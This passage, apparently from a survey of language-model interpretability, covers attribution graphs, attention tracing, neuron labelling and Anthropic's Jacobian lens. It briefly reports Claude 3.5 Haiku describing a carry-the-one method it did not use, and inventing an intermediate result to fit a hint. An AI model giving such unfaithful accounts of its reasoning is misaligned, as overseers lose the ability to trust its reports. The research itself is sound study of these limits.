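For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main routes to the answer. One computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such a pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The other route estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to one for sums near 92. Together the two routes produce 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

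The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has an input of the form p(x) + q(y), so

$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)].$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes both terms on the left positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore first needs features for narrower combinations.

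The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the route for the last digit stopped working, but the estimate of size remained. Haiku confidently answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, as if both ended in 6, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports the division into two routes more strongly than the details of the graph.

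A stronger test used text that does not look like arithmetic, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active there, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the predicted year to 1998. Someone labelling the feature from ordinary passages might have missed its function. Ameisen and colleagues first thought it represented sums ending in 5, and corrected the label only after plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

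When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found no sign of that procedure in the graph. Haiku learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it had to learn to add without them.

### A quarter of prompts, a few hours each

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand each circuit, for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person a year and a half of full-time work and yield about 250 satisfying explanations.

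Researchers also have to train the transcoder first, though they can then use it on any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a modest-sized transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and that training a larger one for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,800 hours.

The failures have several causes. In one case, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that the user had written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Features can also be too narrow. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", yet no single feature was active on all twelve. Graphs also show only active features by default, although a response may depend on a feature that the model has suppressed.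 For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are normally on, and recognising a famous name turns them off.

Interventions confirm some parts of a graph better than others. The graph's values for the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the first feature in the real model. Changes to the corrected replacement and to the real model had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The usual procedure also holds the layers before a chosen point at fixed values, so any effect in those layers automatically agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in Haiku's output. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This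 is good evidence that Haiku used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers advise against relying on the method for safety audits. If a search found no dangerous reasoning, there would still be a significant chance that the method had missed some.

### Tracing attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the original graph showed little more than that Haiku answered "B" because it had attended to the letter B. It didn't show why Haiku attended to that letter, which is the step Lieberum and colleagues had studied in Chinchilla.

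Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap four months later. If sparse autoencoders describe the residual stream at a head's query and key positions as sums of features, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the head's attention score becomes

$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i b_j\,(u_i^{\top} W v_j) + \text{bias and error terms},$$

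where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features draws the head's attention. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions, so researchers look only at the largest.

In the question about the war, the attention heads that carried the answer responded to "correct answer" features on the words of option B. Kamath and colleagues moved these features to another option to test whether they controlled the choice, and report that the experiments confirmed that they did. The heads also generally tended to attend to correct answers, and this tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice reply.

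Self-repair appeared here too. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt", the researchers had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads had been compensating. The method's use of autoencoders on the stream also means that contributions through the MLP blocks no longer add up simply, whereas they do with transcoders. The method explains the score at each position, but researchers still have to find by hand which competing positions mattered.

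### Replication and automated reading

Haiku's weights are private, but outsiders can apply the method to open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library for this, *circuit-tracer*, along with a website run by Neuronpedia for exploring the graphs. The library computes graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users check the graphs by changing features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also released code that reproduces key findings from the methods covered in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. These tools make individual results easier to check, but they do not establish whether the success rate of one in four holds for other models, because that rate rests on the judgement of the team that developed the method.

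Language models could take over some of the reading, but the best-known circuits are poor tests of whether they can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, including its main types of attention head and some of their positions. GPT-5 refers to "the canonical heads reported for GPT-2-small" and credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An agent could therefore score well by recalling the literature instead of analysing the model. An unpublished circuit would be a fairer test, but evaluators would then need another way to know the right answer.

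### Answers that run to thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token. A model that reasons before answering may write thousands of tokens, and at three hours per graph, 2,000 tokens would take about three working years. The graphs also grow with the length of the text. Attention can move information between 1,225 pairs of positions in a text of 50 tokens, and between about 12.5 million pairs in a text of 5,000.

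If researchers knew which tokens were important, they could examine only those. Lindsey and colleagues did this for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" made the second line end in "habit". They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. The line break is an obvious place to look for a plan in a couplet, but in a long attempt to fix a computer program, the decision that determined the outcome might lie at any of several thousand positions, or build up gradually over many of them.

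Reading Haiku's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for tracing its computation. When Haiku received a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Barez and colleagues still describe models as developing reasoning "that we cannot yet trace".

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input. A graph for the 1,500th token takes the previous 1,499 as given, so it can show that a sentence influenced the answer without explaining why the model wrote that sentence. If an intervention, such as suppressing a feature, changes the 200th token, the rest of the text may change too, and the 1,500th tokens of the two versions are then no longer comparable. The researcher can force the model to repeat its original text, but this blocks any effect the intervention would have had by changing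 the text.

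## Reading the neurons of Qwen and Kimi directly

Researchers must train a transcoder before they can trace an attribution graph through Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the transcoder's error terms represent part of the computation that the graph doesn't explain. Neurons are already part of the model, so reading them requires no extra training. Most researchers gave up on interpreting neurons after a series of poor results.

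In 2023, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of a much older model, GPT-2 XL, and then to predict each neuron's activations from its explanation. Cammarata, who started the project, says that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues also got poor results that year with the neurons of their one-layer model. They scored interpretability on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

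Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that a neuron's label also depends on the dataset used to explain it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this result among the reasons for the move away from neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on tax law and 8 on song lyrics. In a collection of court judgments, the twenty passages that activate it most might all concern tax, while on a lyrics website they would all be songs, and each label would fit its own dataset. Mixing the two collections doesn't help if the researcher still reads only the top twenty, because the tax passages would fill the list.

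### One neuron, two poles

The neurons of Llama and Qwen models have a gate, which makes them harder to label than the simpler neurons of InceptionV1. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a neuron's activation is SiLU(g·x)(u·x). When the gate is open, the sign of u·x determines whether the neuron pushes the residual stream along its down vector d or against it. Researchers call the two signs of the activation the neuron's poles.

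Suppose g·x is 2 on both French text and knitting patterns, while u·x is 3 on the French and −3 on the knitting. The neuron's activation is then about 5.3 on the French and −5.3 on the knitting. Someone who sorted passages by the absolute value of the activation would find French and knitting mixed together and call the neuron polysemantic. They would get two clear labels if they sorted the positive and negative activations separately.

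A positive activation can come from an open gate or from a nearly closed one with a very negative u·x, and the two cases may involve quite different inputs. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28 when g·x is near −1.3. If u·x is −20 at that point, the product is about 5.6, slightly more than the French text produced.

### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

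The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because the model, the tools, the standard and the unit being counted all changed. A neuron with French at one pole and knitting at the other counts as two successes in the new audit, but might have counted as one failure in 2023. If nine poles in ten have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81 per cent of neurons have one job at each pole, though many of those would still have two jobs in total.

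The percentage also depends on how far down the list of activations a reader goes. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another neuron, for Donald Trump, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A strict reader could count these as extra jobs. Sometimes the auditing tool was wrong. It labelled some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it checked only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

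Cammarata examined small samples of neurons more closely and found that, judging by their strong activations, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata considers any single score a rough guide, and kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it. Why unlike things share a neuron matters more to the argument than the score does.

Cammarata's answer is recursive generalisation, which the essay also proposes for InceptionV1. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a network would put features together merely because they don't interfere, so knowing one would help very little in predicting the rest. If Cammarata is right, a researcher who has found "diy" has some idea where to look next. But a complete label for the neuron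 must still mention both the letters and the phrase.

The essay extends the findings to models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and describes dense models (those without experts) and mixture-of-experts models as roughly similar. It leaves the details for K3 to a companion paper. K3's expert layers contain about 254 million neurons, or 508 million poles. If the percentages hold, nobody would understand 2 to 4 per cent of these, or 10 to 20 million poles.

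### Keeping only the strongest activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model much smaller than K3. Its five authors, including Cammarata, are all at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, lists another of the five, Tom McGrath, as a founder and the chief scientist. Goodfire stands to gain if neurons prove readable, but Qwen's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiments.

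The researchers described three ways that interpreting neurons could have failed. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, their extreme activations might come from inputs too varied for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Most of the influence came from activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

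The experiment makes it less likely that the important information is spread thinly over thousands of weak activations, which would have made labelling neurons futile. The strongest neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2 per cent of the network's neurons are useless. It also doesn't mean that the strongest neurons are interpretable, since a network could concentrate its activity in a few neurons per token that nobody can describe.

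Whether 2.9 per cent is small depends on the comparison. In the earlier example based on GPT-4, a loss of 2.18 instead of 2.0 was equivalent to losing nine tenths of the training compute. If losses in that range fall steadily with each doubling of compute, a rise of 2.9 per cent would be equivalent to losing about half. Average loss can also hide damage to particular skills. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, which suggests that selecting by strength alone had harmed it.

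### Neurons needed per token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters to see what happens as models grow. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

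| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a person reading one label per second would need about 79 hours to read those for the neurons required for a single token. For the smallest model, it would take about four hours. A smaller share of neurons therefore does little to help someone follow a prediction from beginning to end.

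The counts may overstate how many neurons are needed, since the strongest activations are not necessarily the best ones to keep. A fixed percentage is also a stricter standard for a larger model, because its loss is lower to begin with and 2.9 per cent of it allows a smaller absolute rise in loss. This could explain some of the increase in the counts, but it seems unlikely to explain a factor of twenty.

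inneratom-ai also examined what Goodfire had counted. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, which is 7.8 per cent. They left alone the shared expert, which every token passes through. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule. If all active neurons compete in one ranking, it needs 12 per cent to stay within the same loss. By either count, the model is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

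Part of the apparent tidiness may come from the router. Expert neurons look unusually selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens that reach them. A neuron that receives only computer code, for example, will have a tidy list of top passages. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. The effect may be smaller in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, but the check has not been run on that model.

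### Roles instead of topics

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it and also traced which earlier neurons had driven its activations and how later neurons used its output. They then clustered similar traces into groups they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

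Grouping a neuron's activations by role can give a different number of groups from grouping them by topic. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups by topic, using several language-model agents to divide a neuron's activations into clusters by meaning and describe each separately. It gives the example of a neuron with one cluster for causation and another for prepositions. If later neurons used both signals in the same way, a tracing method could put them in one mode. Neither count is simply correct, because one describes the text and the other describes the computation. Tigges and colleagues concede that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what a researcher counts as one concept, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

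A rare mode can still be important. Suppose the Colorado neuron enters its tornado mode once in 10,000 strong activations. An engineer describing the neuron's average effect can ignore that mode, but the bank's lawyers in the earlier example can't, because the one input that leads to a disclosure might depend on it.

### Testing the descriptions

Research agents then described the neurons, testing their ideas with experiments. A judge model given only a description could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

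Using random text for comparison makes the test easy. The description "references to Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from one about soup even if the neuron responds to all mountainous American states. A harder test would use passages about Utah and Wyoming. How rarely the neuron fires also matters if an engineer wants to use the description to flag passages. Suppose the neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would fire on fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages.

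A stricter test asked whether the description could stand in for the neuron. The judge used it to simulate strong activations token by token, and the researchers checked how much of the damage from removing the neuron these values repaired. The answer was 73 per cent of the damage that could be restored. If L is the loss in each condition, the measure is in effect

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{best}}},$$

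where the best case is the ceiling on what a restoration can achieve. Suppose that removing a neuron adds 0.010 to the loss and that the best restoration takes away 0.008 of this. A score of 73 per cent then means a recovery of about 0.006, or 58 per cent of the whole damage.

This is better evidence than a plausible label, because a description with the right topic but the wrong strengths would do badly. But the test replaces only a single neuron, in its strong range. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on values calculated from descriptions of SAE features, most of what the dictionary had captured was lost. Small errors in thousands of simulated neurons could accumulate in the same way.

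The judge could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong. But this shows only that a description includes one cause of firing, not that it includes them all. The tax-law neuron from earlier would fire strongly on a tax judgment written for it, and the test would not reveal that it also fires on songs.

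All these results also depend on the test material. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents it used. The essay proposes five harder kinds of text: patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, random words, odd tokens known to provoke strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Developers hope that interpretability will warn them about unexpected behaviour, which often starts with unusual inputs. The essay also suggests judging any explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

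### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron that fires on unrelated topics may still have one effect, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector d. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, used this fact to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They interpreted each neuron's d with the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe this lens in *Circuits Updates* as a way to find which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers.

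One neuron in layer 28 fires on two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", but an automated description of its activating texts doesn't include the name. The neuron also shows why poles matter, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its down vector.

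Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts are more spread out, so they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

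These experiments support Goodfire's main claim with a different model and method. A rate of 1 per cent could still matter, because 100,000 activations on one token would then include 1,000 mixed contributions. The method also works best if d means the same thing at every strength, which may not always be true. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results show that such effects are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary neurons.

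Pushing neurons very hard can produce striking results that are difficult to interpret. The *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it replied "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

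It would be rash to call this the smallpox neuron, because it may do something more general that happens to have this effect in one test, like the transistors whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong. The strongest push was 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, far beyond an ordinary contribution, and the library used only one prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the replies, and no person checked its labels. The clearest personas were fairly stable, however, and 536 of 580 appeared again when a different number of prompts were processed together.

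### Crowding in the residual stream

Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity.

The stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write into a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per dimension. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that a mechanism to correct the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Fourth, a method for decomposing a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

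The interference argument is easy to check roughly. Suppose 10,000 earlier neurons are active at strength 1, with down vectors of length 1 that point in random directions. Each changes a later neuron's gate input by about 1/64, sometimes up and sometimes down. Together they typically change it by

$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000}}{64} \approx 1.6,$$

which is more than the contribution of 1 from an earlier neuron whose down vector matches the gate exactly. Real neurons don't point in random directions, and training presumably reduces the noise. But the example shows why a model can't compress everything at once without paying for it.

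By contrast, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the neurons as polysemantic and expect researchers to need a larger set of features. They also raise a more troubling problem, which applies even if Linsefors and Cammarata are right. Interpretable parts have to communicate through the narrow stream, so two parts that never interact in practice can still have a large weight between them. For two neurons, this weight could be the dot product of one's down vector with the other's gate vector. Someone who read the labels and then the weights might conclude that a neuron for chess influences one for French cooking, even though no text activates both. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights and trained a one-layer model to study them.

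Combinations of neurons may also have meanings that are missing from the labels of single neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) describes features built from a few neurons that fire together, using a method related to the factorisation that Jonas and Kording applied to their chip. In experiments on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than SAE features did, and the same combinations recurred in related features. Individual neurons can still be readable, much as words with clear meanings can form idioms, but an accurate dictionary of single neurons could omit what they mean in combination.

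### Naming parts and explaining behaviour

The first objections to Cammarata's essay came in October, before Goodfire published its measurements. *Media Monitor*, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, which did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thought the claim stretched the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

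Potts's first complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in November, because Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, have now tested parts of the hypothesis. The second still stands. Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent refer to different things, since Cammarata counts poles with an identifiable job, whereas Hilton is talking about understanding how the model works.

An engineer can label every neuron in a network correctly and still not know whether the network is safe. Suppose two networks each have a neuron A that fires when a bank customer asks for an account balance, and a neuron B that fires when the account belongs to someone else. Each network discloses the balance if its score is positive. The score is A − 2B in the first network and A − ½B in the second. When a customer asks about a stranger's account, A and B are both 1, so the first network gets −1 and refuses,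 while the second gets ½ and discloses the balance. The labels are the same in both networks, so the engineer also needs the weights between the neurons and the output to know which network is safe. In a real model, there are a great many neurons in between.

Neurons can also be parts of that larger explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through neurons without training a transcoder or an SAE. Most of the team work at Transluce, which is separate from Goodfire, and they first released the work in November 2025. They found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as those made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. When a model was asked questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, small sets of neurons represented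 intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and steering those neurons could change the answer.

The circuit here needs only 100 neurons, compared with 286,000 in Gemma 3, mostly because the researchers were explaining different things. Arora and colleagues needed the neurons that influence the choice between two forms of a verb, whereas inneratom-ai needed enough neurons to preserve the model's entire prediction, including its grammar, topic and style. A small circuit can therefore explain one choice well but leave nearly everything else about the prediction at that token unexplained.

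Partial explanations can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text, selecting them by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. By comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original, an auditor could also find behaviour that the fine-tuning had hidden. The comparison narrows the search to what changed, so the auditor doesn't need to explain everything the two models share.

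## Translating Claude's activations into words

Someone who reads a model's neurons directly may have to combine hundreds of thousands of labels to work out what the model represents at one token. Anthropic published two methods in 2026 that instead translate the whole residual stream vector at one position into words. The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used to interpret neurons' outputs, gives a ranked list of words. A natural language autoencoder writes a description a few paragraphs long. Neither method requires the researcher to choose a property in advance, as a probe does.

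### How the Jacobian lens works

An older method, the logit lens, compares the residual stream at an intermediate layer with the stored token vectors that the model normally uses only after its last layer. It works well in late layers but less reliably in earlier ones, because the direction that represents a concept can change from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) corrects for these changes.

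They calculate how a small change in the stream at one layer would change the final stream, at the same position and at every later one. A table of such effects, with an entry for each pair of an earlier and a final number, is a Jacobian. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; i\le j}\; \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}.$$

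Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the stream vector at layer ℓ and position i, and $y_j$ is the final stream vector at position j. The mean covers every prompt p and every pair of positions in which j is the same as i or later. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the averaged table and score the result against the stored token vectors, which form the matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

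Norm rescales the vector to a standard size, and softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one. The top tokens are the ones the activation would make the model more likely to write, next or later, on average across contexts. Once the researchers have the table, readouts take little computing. For a stream as wide as Llama-3.1-8B's, the table has about 17 million entries per layer.

Because the lens averages effects across prompts, it can miss anything whose effect depends heavily on context. Suppose that raising one number in the stream by 0.1 raises the later score for "spider" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another. The average effect is 2 per unit, so the lens counts this number towards "spider". Raising a second number by 0.1 raises the score for "ant" by 0.2 in the first prompt and lowers it by 0.2 in the second. Its average effect is zero, so the lens gives it no weight,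 although it matters in both prompts. Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, to separate what the model could talk about in general from what it does with a concept in one context.

A Jacobian is also a first-order approximation, which treats slopes as constant. For example, when a neuron's gate input is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the slope of SiLU is about −0.05. The first-order estimate is therefore that raising the input by 6 lowers SiLU by about 0.3. SiLU actually rises by about 1.8, because the gate opens. The lens replaces every layer between the activation and the output with this kind of straight-line estimate.

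### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens at intermediate layers. It could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream. If the columns of V are the lens vectors for the two words, the swap is

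$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde c - c).$$

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in h, allowing for the vectors' overlap, and c̃ is c with its two entries swapped. If h contains 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing else. After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6.

Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of intermediate concepts had to be made in earlier layers than direct swaps of the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" vector worked only because it already partly encoded the answer "6".

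The same swap should also work for different questions about one subject. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

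The lens can also show the steps of a calculation. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top readout in Opus 4.5 was 21 about 70 per cent of the way through its layers, then 42, and finally 49. Activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered for the result. The readout gives the intermediate results but not the method, so it wouldn't show whether a model adds by carrying digits or by combining a last digit with a rough estimate, which is the method Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

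### Inside and outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the stream that the lens can describe the J-space. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so combining any number of them could probably produce any activation. The J-space therefore includes only positive-weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25. For each activation, the researchers find the closest such sum and count the remainder as outside the J-space.

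After the researchers subtracted what random directions would explain, the part inside accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations at any layer. But it influenced the answers much more than the part outside did in two experiments with Sonnet 4.5. In both, they built a vector for each concept without using the lens, split it into the parts inside and outside, and swapped each part separately.

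| Task | Variance of the concept vector inside the J-space | Success when swapping the inside part | Success when swapping the outside part | Outside part, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Using an unspoken intermediate step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the first task, a swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs, and in the second, if the new answer ranked first. The first result follows partly from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on later words. The second is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that the directions used for reporting are also used for reasoning.

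Sonnet 4.5 needed the J-space for some tasks but not others. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, the model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero with the heaviest version of this ablation, and summaries and translations became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

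A model can use information that doesn't appear in the lens readout. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires tracking their length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when a question required the count. A harmful behaviour that a model had practised often enough might not show up in the readout either.

Another limit is that the lens names only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The readout is also just a list of words, which doesn't show how they are related. If it contained "customer", "stranger" and "balance", an engineer at a bank still wouldn't know who was asking about whose account. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could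 put into words or contain something the lens fails to read. Some readouts from later layers also make no sense, and the researchers did not measure how often.

### The comparison with the brain's workspace

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does a similar job, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

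According to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark and accept several of the similarities between Claude and the brain. In both, the workspace's contents are available for report, many processes can use them, and routine work happens outside the workspace.

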